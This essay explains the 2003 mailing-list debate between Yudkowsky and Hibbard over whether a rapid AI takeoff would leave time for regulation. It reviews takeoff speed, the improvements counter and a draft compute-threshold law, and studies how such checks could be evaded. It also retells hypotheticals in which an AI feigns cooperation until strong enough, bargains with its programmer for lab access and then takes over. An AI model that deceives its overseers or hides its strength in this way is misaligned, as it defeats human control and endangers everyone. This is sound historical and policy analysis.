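# Would a rapid AI takeoff outpace society's response? The argument of 2003 and the evidence since

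## The 2003 debate and its terms

A rapid AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. In May 2003, a few researchers and enthusiasts argued by email about whether laws, governments and public opinion would respond before such a takeoff was over.

The answer depends on two lengths of time. The window for action is the time between general recognition that AI has become dangerous and the point after which human action no longer matters. The response time is how long a society needs to recognise a problem, agree on a measure, enact it and enforce it. Ordinary politics has a chance if the window is longer than the response time, but if it is shorter, only what people have prepared beforehand can help.

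### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and most of the argument is about how long the transition would take.

A hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months, according to *AI takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online community that later grew out of these email discussions. People usually picture one system improving itself until it is far ahead of everything else. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. The Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* says it might take that long because the learning algorithm may need more computing power than the hardware can supply, or because the AI may depend on real-world feedback, which comes only in real time. In the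 2003 messages, a soft takeoff also implied that many developers would advance together. Ben Goertzel, one of the debaters, expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, between the two.

Believers in a hard takeoff expected it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each improvement helps produce the next. A seed AI is an AI built to start that process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread the idea, described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code (*Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice published by the Foresight Institute in 2000).

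In the 2003 texts, "singularity" means the period when superintelligence makes change too fast for people to follow. It is distinct from the arrival of the first intelligent machine, and some debaters put decades between the two.

### Good and Vinge on speed

By 2003 the idea was about forty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965 as "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good began as an advocate. He wrote in his opening line that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the line and the central passages.

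He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

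Despite the word "explosion", Good's argument does not specify how fast the machines would improve. His reasoning would hold equally well whether each machine took a week or ten years to produce a better one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but that forecast concerns only when the explosion would start.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, basing the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, progress would be much faster and would include the creation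 of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

Vinge supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Vinge thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible. He said that "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, the human era would already have ended. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on here, and the days and months do not come from a calculation.

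Vinge was also pessimistic about government, but for a reason that would apply even to a takeoff lasting fifty years. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the threat, the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation would be so compelling that a ban in one place would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. He also allowed that the singularity might never come. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

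### The mailing lists and the people on them

By 2003 these ideas had a regular forum in SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, transhumanism and risks to human survival. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky had argued on an older list, Extropians, that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they know. By the same account, he then split off a new list for the most shocking material. AGI was the biggest topic there.

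The other forum, the AGI list, took its name from a new term. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the other suggestions. One attraction was that it avoided "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article. Yudkowsky listed his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as forthcoming in a volume whose title used both the old and new terms, *Real AI: New Approaches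 to Artificial General Intelligence*.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) described a goal, since no such system existed. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but the blog New Savanna describes the AI of the period as a collection of narrow systems, because competence required many detailed procedures that programmers could build up only one domain at a time. AGI work differed in explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term, according to the publisher's description of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

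Four people matter most for what follows.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that, by the date in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, began in July 2000 and later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected a hard takeoff.
- Ben Goertzel was building an AI system called Novamente. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, give his later positions as chairman of the company of the same name and founder of the AGI conference series.
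- Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin in Madison and had written a book on how to make superintelligent machines safe. He expected a soft takeoff and wanted government regulation.
- Peter Voss was an entrepreneur with a background in electronics and software whose company was trying to build an AGI. He too expected the transition to be quick, and Voss (2006) reported that his company projected success in three to six years.

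Yudkowsky and Goertzel had disagreed about how fast AI would advance well before Hibbard joined the debate. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, an early message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that gained intelligence slowly and kept operating within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid ascent was more likely, or at least to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

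Two years later, Goertzel and Yudkowsky still disagreed, now about what an AI would learn first. In *RE: Seed AI*, Goertzel (2002) argued that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own code, because purposeful self-modification is harder than mastering language. Yudkowsky expected the reverse, because an AI "lives right next to source code" and can experiment with it freely, but has no such access to the world that human language describes. They agreed that the order would affect the takeoff, and that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if Yudkowsky's kind of seed AI came first. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

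### May 2003

The debate began over politics. SIAI had published guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts for the good of people, and a longer analysis, *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI). CFAI argued that any AI regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". It described the existing safeguard as the fact that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right.

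On 9 May, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called this a fundamental error. He posted the text to both lists under the heading *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would give their AIs the value of profit, and governments would give theirs the values of political and military power. In his view, only a strong public movement driving regulation, with an agency to monitor development, could make these owners build AI that served everyone. He also objected on technical grounds that SIAI had left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, had described friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent AI could work out, and had relied on too simple a model of intelligence. He did not mention the speed of the takeoff.

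Yudkowsky (2003) raised the prospect of a rapid takeoff in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a reply to Hibbard sent less than six hours later, early on 10 May. He wrote that governments were no more trustworthy than individuals, and that the real danger was that someone would destroy the world by accident. He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's proposals relied on, and rejected them all. The third was that there would be no seed AI, no rapid recursive self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, only a gradual arrival in which everyone's technology improved at about the same rate. Yudkowsky was concerned about AIs that "go FOOM", meaning that they rapidly improve themselves. He was quite relaxed about powerful programs that could not do this, and said he might write off the disputes over them as ordinary politics.

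Hibbard could have taken up this large concession. In his reply of 11 May, he instead protested that he had never assumed any such thing, and pointed to his book's discussion of training young AIs and of how AI would evolve. He did not estimate how long a takeoff would last. Three days later another list member, Durant Schoon (2003), raised the issue again in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that in the worst case people could not control a "rapid ascent" when it occurred, and no regulatory guidelines would help. Hibbard answered on 16 May that the main danger came from powerful people and institutions who would use the singularity for their own interests. He quoted the passage about rapid ascent in full but replied only to a remark about happiness that came after it.

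Meanwhile, the tone of the debate got worse. On 21 May, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that Hibbard's faith in Americans was touching but undeserved, because most of them believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard later wrote on his own site that SIAI's contempt for the democratic process reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

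On 23 May, Goertzel wrote that the key issue, among the many now mixed together, was a division over takeoff speed. Some people thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, through a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement in one system. Others expected to approach true AI gradually, in which case regulation and careful peer review could matter. He said Hibbard was exploring the safeguards that a soft takeoff would allow, while much of what SIAI wrote was more relevant to a hard one. He added that his own forecast of a semi-hard takeoff "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

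Hibbard accepted this as the place to start. His message of 26 May, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), quotes Goertzel's remark and finally gives his own timing: perhaps decades until the first intelligent machines, then years or decades more until the singularity. If he was wrong, and the singularity came too quickly for the public and the government to act once they realised that machines were becoming intelligent, then nobody need worry about regulation, "because it will be too late". If they did have time, he was sure they would use it. Yudkowsky could have agreed with the first of these two claims. On this point, the two men still differed over the factual question of how fast AI would advance and in their guesses about how governments would behave.

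The thread continued for a few more days and moved away from timing. Also on 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds of a safe singularity. On the 29th, Hibbard offered a draft requiring any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second to start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that a threshold of 10¹⁵ would be low enough to keep machines below it from being significantly more intelligent than humans. He linked to a facility as the kind of place where machine intelligence would probably first appear, and it ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of his threshold.

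Yudkowsky replied the same day that an AI could satisfy such a rule with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. He went on to say that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". On 30 May Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and wrote that everyone would have to decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

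## The case that the transition would be too quick

In May 2003 Hibbard granted that regulation would be pointless if the singularity came before governments could act. The people who expected it to come that fast gave their reasons piecemeal, in messages and papers written between 1998 and 2006. With the unstated steps filled in, their argument goes like this:

1. A fairly capable AGI can do the work of improving AI.
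2. Once it can, its capability grows very quickly. This is the rate-of-advance premise.
3. Legal, political and social institutions act slowly.
4. They start to act only once the danger is plain.
5. So the window for action is shorter than the response time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from the research group Forethought, restates premises 2 and 3 together. It warns that the world would have to handle its problems on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

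"Quickly" and "slowly" have meaning here only relative to each other. A takeoff of three years is quick if a law takes six years and slow if a law takes six months. Write W for the window for action and R for the response time. Let H be the head start, meaning how long before general recognition of the danger a society begins to respond. The society is too late if

W + H < R.

Premise 2 makes W small, premise 3 makes R large, and premise 4 sets H to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the window is six months, the response takes three years and nobody starts early. Society is then two and a half years late. The conclusion fails if any one of the three premises fails. If AI improves slowly, the window might be twenty years. If a legislature can pass and enforce an emergency law in four months, it finishes two months before the window closes. If lawmakers start five years before the general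 alarm, their three-year response is complete before the window opens.

A critic therefore has to refute only one of the three premises, but by a wide enough margin to change the conclusion. If the window were two years instead of six months, society would still respond a year too late.

Premise 1 is a reason to believe premise 2, but rapid growth could also have another cause, or could merely look rapid to us. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a later introduction to the subject, shows how the window could be short even without self-improvement. It places animals and people on one scale of intelligence. Rats score 30 and chimps 60, while all humans fall between the "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, with the average person at 98. In its example, computers match rats in 2020, chimps in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far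 above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot.

The computers in this example gain a steady two points a year. They seem to speed up only because the human range is so narrow. Someone who waited until the computers reached average human ability to start worrying would have six years left. The dates are invented and the result depends heavily on the choice of scale, so this is weak evidence about the real window. Still, rejecting recursive self-improvement is not enough to show that the window is long.

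The argument applies whatever the AI's goals are. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) hoped for something like an outcome in which a Friendly AI develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route. It then becomes a sort of operating system for all matter in human space and prevents people from harming each other. Finally, it offers everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and having their mind uploaded to a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. No parliament would have voted on any of this, and if the takeoff lasted hours, there would be no time for a vote.

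So an AI's hostility affects how much harm a late response does, but not whether society responds late. The argument doesn't require human malice either. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the largest computers were dangerous because their owners might reach AI by brute force, without really understanding what they were building.

### Reasons to expect very fast growth

Yudkowsky defended premise 2 in a September 1998 message to the economist Robin Hanson, writing that a seed AI would progress by "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that if each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to find the next, the AI improves rapidly; otherwise, progress stalls until people intervene or add computing power. Slow and steady self-improvement would need a balance between the two, and Yudkowsky thought the process "inherently unbalanced".

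Hanson had argued that people's long history of making themselves more capable ought to count as evidence. In his view, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy, valuable ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Improvement also happens across a whole economy, not in a single creature alone. Big, easy gains are very rare, and he asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of them.

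Yudkowsky replied that the human cases are the wrong comparison because evolution optimised humans, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He also thought that evolution, over long periods, shows ages of stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons. He saw AI research as a few big wins among a great many useless failures. He argued that if progress is this jerky without feedback, feedback should make it more so.

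Yudkowsky's argument is about the shape of the curve, not how long a snap lasts. He allowed that a seed AI might run slowly enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". His reasoning would fit a ten-year snap as well as a ten-hour one.

Yudkowsky also said that the location of the first bottleneck was a guess, and the time available to respond depends heavily on it. People would get an unmistakable warning and some time to use it if the first snap stalled at the level of a good human researcher, but neither if it ran straight through to superintelligence. He did not claim to be certain, but he expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough, so slow progress at first would not be evidence against a fast takeoff later.

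Yudkowsky's 2001 paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists "weeks or hours to superintelligence" among the assumptions a designer of Friendly AI should make, whereas a cautious forecaster would assume "months or years". He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly in heavy trucks. He added that the stakes are so unequal that a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence scenario should count as much as the certainty of one involving a traffic-control AI.

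Someone could accept these reasons to prepare for a hard takeoff while thinking one very unlikely. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he considered it the most likely scenario, not just because it was the safe one to plan for.

Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from the speed of hardware. He wrote that a machine exploiting the full potential of two-gigahertz transistors could conceivably go "a very, very long way in an hour". Such a transistor can switch about seven trillion times in an hour, but we can infer little from that about how far the machine would get unless we know how many operations it takes to find one useful improvement. He did not estimate that number here.

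A second hardware argument in the same work concerns the effect of delay. Yudkowsky held that the point at which a takeoff becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code. In March 2001 a single chip performed around a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. The longer researchers took to build AI, the more computing power they would have when they succeeded. A takeoff could then start from a less intelligent AI and would go faster once it started.

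If Yudkowsky was right, a law that slowed AI research while chips kept improving would shorten the window it was supposed to protect. A limit on hardware would avoid this problem, and the draft rule Hibbard later offered set a threshold in operations per second. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could stop the growth of computing power worldwide. He wanted supporters of that claim to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case, before he would take it seriously.

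Voss (2006) predicted a "firm take-off" lasting months, which he thought would be much faster than the legal system could move or society could adapt. He placed this between two extremes. Some people expected the singularity within twenty-four hours of an AI becoming ready to learn for itself, and others expected AIs to take twenty to fifty years to grow smarter than people. Voss did not expect it to happen within hours because there are practical limits on how fast anyone can build hardware and redesign systems.

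Voss gave no calculation to support his estimate of months, and he did not say how long the legal system takes. His forecast of when AGI would arrive was wrong. In early 2006 he expected it within three to six years, with a more cautious limit of ten, but there was still no AGI in 2016. An AI that arrives late can still take off quickly, but the failed forecast is a reason to put less trust in his view of the takeoff. He had been convinced that no fundamental technology remained to be invented, and someone who underestimates how hard it is to reach AGI may also underestimate the difficulty of what comes after it.

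### Why the alarm might come late

Premise 4 also needs support, because a society that expected trouble could start work on its response years before the trouble was obvious. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think that even the people closest to the AI might see nothing wrong.

Early in 2003 he described to Goertzel a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality comes down to rational self-interest and that an AI can improve no faster than at a steady rate. So the programmer builds a purely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. Because the AI depends on him for most of its information, cooperating is in its interest, and it seems to be learning good behaviour just as he expected.

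Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to recognise both mistakes. It works out that the programmer expects nothing much cleverer than Einstein, and it offers to design a far better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. Within a year it has turned the solar system into computing material. Yudkowsky thought it would really take much less time, but he chose a year because he knew Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI could improve itself.

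The story cannot support premise 2, because Yudkowsky assumed the rapid growth. It is more useful on premise 4. The programmer works with the AI constantly but gets no warning, because everything it does agrees with his theory. An inspector who relied on his reports would get no warning either.

Yudkowsky used the same idea against Hibbard's draft regulation. In the message about smiling mannequins, which Hibbard quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI built to the rule would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. If so, a regulator could learn very little from years of good behaviour. This reasoning assumes that the AI judges its own strength well. A weaker AI that misbehaved too early and failed would give people the warning they needed.

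His other example was a real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which discovered new rules of thumb, including rules for improving its own rules. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching it on, since no such system had ever existed, and that nobody had considered the risk. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously the possibility that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at three in a million, and some of them later wrote a paper showing that it could not happen. The comparison is a little unfair to Lenat, because Eurisko did not take off and indifference may have been the correct response. But the lack of concern is some evidence that AI researchers of the time were not looking for the danger.

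Yudkowsky proposed an alarm for programmers, which he called an "improvements counter". In his example, a self-improving system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it made 50,000 within twenty-four hours, it would stop trying to improve and call its programmers. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. The system would check the count after every improvement, because checking hourly might be too slow. He admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements.

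A counter like this could allow more time to respond, but only for the people running the project. Yudkowsky wrote that any deliberate slowdown had to be short compared with the project's lead, or a less careful project would overtake it.

He also did not want the public to be warned. If a project found itself in a hard takeoff, he hoped it would call SIAI's adviser on Friendliness, and he wanted that adviser to tell nobody else, not even him. He feared a "global apocalyptic panic", although he thought the project might be able to continue in public view if society had become used to the idea by then. If the developers keep a takeoff secret until it is over, society has no chance to respond, even if the takeoff lasts a year.

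Others on the lists expected the public to know well in advance. In October 2000 a participant signing as "Hal" argued that progress towards human-level AI would remain slow and frustrating. Companies would put each improvement to work at once, so the public would know roughly what AI could do and would be debating the ethical and practical problems long before any superhuman AI appeared. Hal rejected premise 2 and therefore premise 4.

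Refuting premise 2 also somewhat weakens premise 4, because slow growth lengthens the window and makes an early start more likely. Refuting premise 4 does less to weaken premise 2, since novels, campaigners or researchers might alarm people years in advance and the takeoff could still be fast.

### Acting too late and acting badly

The argument so far has been that institutions are slow. In much of his writing about government, Yudkowsky argues instead that it would act badly however much time it had. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both lead to the conclusion that regulation will not save us.

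Of the six assumptions that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, only the one about seed AI and hard takeoff is about speed. Two others are that AIs are merely powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, and that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, with everyone using much the same theory. The remaining three concern what a regulator could know or decide: that AI morality is an easy problem, that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe, and that the important choices are ones officials could understand and citizens would have reason to vote on. If Yudkowsky was right to reject those three, regulation might fail even with a century's notice.

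*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* explains his reasons more fully. He expected a committee, or Congress, to enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible to it. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature demanded something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought these proposals assumed that an AI naturally wants to dominate and must be restrained. Legislators who shared this assumption, he thought, would ban the parts of his design that let an AI correct mistakes in its own goals, because they would see those parts as loopholes.

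His second reason was that inspectors would have nothing suitable to check. In nanotechnology, by contrast, the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended that any self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can verify that fairly easily. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into cleanly separated parts). Programmers who do not understand the idea will write code that looks modular but isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that was objectively verifiable in court and also guaranteed a Friendly AI.

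By his reasoning, a board of experts would not solve this. It could help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and even then the board's mistakes might do more harm to the other projects than it prevented at the weaker one.

The argument about verification is strong, but it applies to more than governments, because nobody in 2003 had the knowledge a regulator would have needed. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that even he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. The claim about Congress is a much weaker argument, a prediction about how politicians think. Yudkowsky supported it with the proposals he had heard, and cited no record of how legislatures had handled earlier technologies. By 29 May he was writing that democracy has "known bugs", and that people who feel they have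 the voters' authority lack the humility to survive the singularity. Samantha Atkins had made a similar complaint about the voters, many of whom, she wrote, barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard called such views "an ignorant prejudice".

Two further objections were about enforcement rather than speed, and would apply even to a law passed twenty years early. When Hal suggested that a worried society might create "Turing Police" to restrict AI research, Brian Atkins, the director of SIAI, asked whether, in an age of strong encryption, the government was going to watch every line of code typed by every hacker on the planet. Voss likewise thought that nobody could legislate AGI away, because too many people around the world already had the essential knowledge.

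Time still makes some difference to how well a government acts. Yudkowsky conceded that Congress might be taught to understand his theory very well, but he said he would like to see that happen before anyone relied on it. More years would give legislators more chance to learn, and haste would presumably make things worse. He thought public misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time", and that a panic would make politicians much more likely to approve and carry out unworkable policies.

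That last fear is hard to reconcile with the timing argument, because regulation could do serious damage only if it arrived early enough to matter. If a government can carry out a bad law before the takeoff is over, it can act in time, and either premise 3 or premise 4 is false. Perhaps Yudkowsky was imagining a panic years before any takeoff, in which case institutions would be acting before the danger was plain. Or perhaps he thought that frightened legislatures move fast.

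The two complaints also call for different remedies. If institutions are competent but slow, people can draft laws in advance and agree on what should trigger them. If institutions would act badly, drafting early just means a bad law is ready sooner, and the useful work is to improve what legislators know or keep the decision away from them. SIAI chose a policy it thought would work in either case, which it called "selective support". This meant picking the technology you want to come first and trying to speed it up, which for SIAI was Friendly AI. Yudkowsky liked that, unlike regulation, selective support could start to help before its supporters had any political power.

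## The case that society would have time to react

Hibbard's remedy, unlike selective support, needed a public movement, a law and an agency to enforce it. These would take time, but he thought society would have plenty. In his messages of May 2003, he explained why he expected AI to develop slowly, predicted how voters would respond and, when Yudkowsky pressed him, drafted a law.

### Why the transition would take years or decades

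Hibbard expected a long wait for the first intelligent machines and then a long gap between those machines and the singularity, and he gave separate reasons for each. Only the gap affects how long society would have to act, because the wait just determines when that time starts.

He expected the wait to last decades because he saw no real progress on the grounding problem, which is how to tie a system's symbols to sensory experience. In his view, nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought reasoning and planning also had to be grounded in learning, and that solving the problem would take much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

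He expected difficult technical problems to continue after the first signs of machine intelligence, though he did not say what they would be. Two years later, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) made this a general rule that unforeseen problems always delay complex technologies. The rule is a fair summary of experience, but people solved the problems in every past case. Believers in a hard takeoff expected the AI to solve them, so they could accept the rule for every earlier technology and still reject it for AI.

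His other reason for expecting a long gap was that intelligence needs experience to reach its potential. Using intelligence well ("we might call this wisdom") takes many fine value judgements, which a mind can learn to make only from experience, and humans need decades to mature. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but it might also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

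This is the better argument, because it identifies something that faster chips might not speed up. But Hibbard's own prediction of 9 May counts against it. He had written that the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. A machine that held a million conversations at once would accumulate thirty years of conversation in about sixteen minutes. It would still have to wait years to find out whether its advice on a marriage or an investment had been good. So the need for experience would slow a takeoff a great deal only if most of the lessons that matter take years to learn, and Hibbard did not show that they do.

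He also doubted that anyone could keep the first intelligent machines secret for long, because he expected them to be built in a wealthy, open society with many whistle-blowers, such as the United States. He thought a machine built to SIAI's friendliness goal would create the singularity openly. But Yudkowsky's instructions were that SIAI's adviser should tell nobody about a hard takeoff, which suggests otherwise.

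### What frightened voters would do

Hibbard was confident that public fear would lead politicians to regulate AI. He thought science fiction had already primed people for the dangers. When machines started to surprise them with their intelligence, many would be frightened, and "then politicians will get excited", he wrote. He thought politicians would be no more likely to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

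Hibbard had already used nuclear power as an example on 11 May, when he answered Yudkowsky's doubt that government workers could tell whether an AI design was safe. He replied that we expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that Americans, still doubtful about safety, had decided democratically to stop building new ones. The example supports his claim that worried voters can overrule a powerful industry. It also suggests that they might go further than he wanted, because a halt to construction is closer to a ban than to regulation. Hibbard did not say how long any of this took, and although he gave a figure for the time available to respond to AI, he never estimated how long a legislature would need to act.

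Hibbard saw three possible policies:

- **Prohibit AI**, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Hibbard thought this politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and it would be hard to agree on where to stop. He also thought it technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway unless technological progress stopped worldwide.
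- **Allow AI without regulation**, which he took to be the policy of SIAI and most members of the SL4 list. He thought voters would never accept it. He also thought it would almost certainly be unsafe, because wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe AIs, and even well-meaning ones might compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons.
- **Allow AI and regulate it**. He chose this as the best of a set of bad alternatives.

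Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 1.0. If he was right, even an imperfect law would be worth having. But he gave no calculation for the figure, and Yudkowsky thought a law like Hibbard's could itself be fatal.

Critics on the lists also objected that a law would slow down the projects that obeyed it and let outlaws win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would be slowed down too, because they would have to hide their computers, designers and network connections, while the government could fund something like the Manhattan Project. The US federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion and the defence budget $0.4 trillion, and he found it easy to imagine a safe-AI project on that scale once voters were alarmed. He called the possibility of AI in unregulated countries "a disturbing problem", but hoped that democracies, being richer, would create a safe singularity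 before anyone else created an unsafe one.

Hibbard conceded that regulation would be too late if the singularity left no time to act after people noticed the danger, but he did not concede that this was likely. He and Yudkowsky agreed that the value of regulation depended heavily on the speed of the takeoff, but disagreed about how fast it would be.

In both his concession and his plan, Hibbard counted time from when people notice the danger. He wrote that the political drive for regulation would not be serious until machines showed real intelligence. Regulation before then would be "counter-productive", because researchers had plenty of experiments but nothing approaching success. Like his opponents, he set the head start H to zero in the inequality W + H < R, so his case depended entirely on a long window.

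### The draft law

Yudkowsky said that no advocate of AI regulation had yet met his challenge to name one enforceable regulation. Hibbard accepted the challenge, but warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

His rule required learning machines above the threshold of 10¹⁵ operations per second to start with human happiness as their only goal. He defined a learning system as one whose responses to inputs change over time. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that algorithm would supply the goal. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn. Owners of large but harmless learning systems could apply for exemptions, subject to inspection.

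He proposed a strict way to enforce it and a milder one. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. The project might include several competing designs, and its huge resources would draw talented designers away from illegal work. Under the milder version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they had complied. In both cases, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

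Hibbard proposed starting the search for outlaws at the chip factories, because there are far fewer factories than chips. Manufacturers would build a detector into every chip faster than 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second, which is a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the main threshold. If the chip was working with enough others on one tightly connected problem, it would stop unless it had an inspection certificate. A government could also ban open sales of these faster chips and confine them to inspected server centres. The police could also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people, and such people take bribes and get into feuds.

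These measures would probably work best against a large project in one place, but would be weak against many slow chips. One of Hibbard's "wild cards", events that could upset the plan, was Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. In 2001, Yudkowsky had put the speed of a single chip at roughly a billion operations per second. A million chips at that speed would together perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but none would be fast enough to need a detector.

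An inspector could also measure a machine's speed much more easily than its goals. The definition of learning leaves another gap, because a system that developers trained and then froze would no longer change its responses over time. The rule would therefore cover the training but not the finished product.

The draft also relied on a forecast about hardware. Hibbard wrote that the technology behind steady chip improvements would reach its limit at about 10¹² operations per second. Ordinary users would need no more than that for pictures and sound, so the legal threshold would hardly affect them. But if chips kept doubling in speed every two years from a billion operations per second in 2001, they would reach 10¹² around 2021 and 10¹⁵ around 2041, when a single chip would cross the main legal threshold. Legislators would then have to either raise the threshold repeatedly, which would let more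 powerful learning machines through, or inspect ordinary computers.

The threshold might also have missed the first machine with human-level intelligence. Hibbard had linked to Japan's Earth Simulator as a likely birthplace of machine intelligence, and that supercomputer was far slower than his limit. If a machine there could make its own software more efficient, as Yudkowsky expected, it might become far more intelligent without performing more operations per second, and the law would never apply to it. Hibbard recognised a version of this problem in another of his wild cards, the possibility that Goertzel's Novamente might show human-level intelligence at only 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

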